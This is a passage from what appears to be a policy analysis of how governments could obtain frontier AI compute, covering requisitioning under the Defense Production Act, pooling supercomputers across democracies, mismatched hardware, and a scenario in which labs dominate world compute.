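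Nationalising or requisitioning compute would work best for the United States, because OpenAI's end-2025 research compute was only about 6% of what the five American hyperscalers owned. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first, which might secure compute without a change of ownership. The administration has shown little sign of wanting this for science, and the Department of Energy is asking private investors to pay for its next large machine.

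Other governments have far less to requisition. CNAS estimates that 90% of the compute for frontier AI is in the United States and China. If the same share holds for the 12 to 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, all other countries together had 1.2 to 1.6 million, much of it belonging to American companies. A government that seized a foreign cloud company's data centre would also risk losing access to spare parts, software support and new chips, and its stock of compute would then quickly fall behind.

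Pooling several countries' machines would avoid that conflict. The seven programmes outside China and the United States have at most about 206,000 H100e combined, or 24% of OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025 and probably 6 to 11% a year later. Adding the United States would raise the total to about 340,000. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue for a coalition of democracies to build AI infrastructure, but they focus on where new data centres should go rather than on sharing existing supercomputers.

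Spreading machines across several sites would hinder research less than it would hinder one very large training run. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's development spending in 2024, and many of the smaller experiments could run in separate countries. A joint programme could therefore do useful frontier research without a giant campus, especially if it used all its machines on one question for several months.

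Differences in hardware would make this hard. Much of the American total comes from Intel and AMD chips, while Europe and Japan mostly use Nvidia's, so researchers would have to adapt and test their software on each. Each government would also have to take computing time away from its own scientists. The delays to the gigafactories show how slowly joint purchases can move, even among EU members.

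States might still gain ground if the labs' growth slows. In an illustrative scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold a fifth of world compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow little faster than chip production. A three-year public build would then lose much less ground, but governments would have to compete with everyone else for the remaining fifth of world compute.
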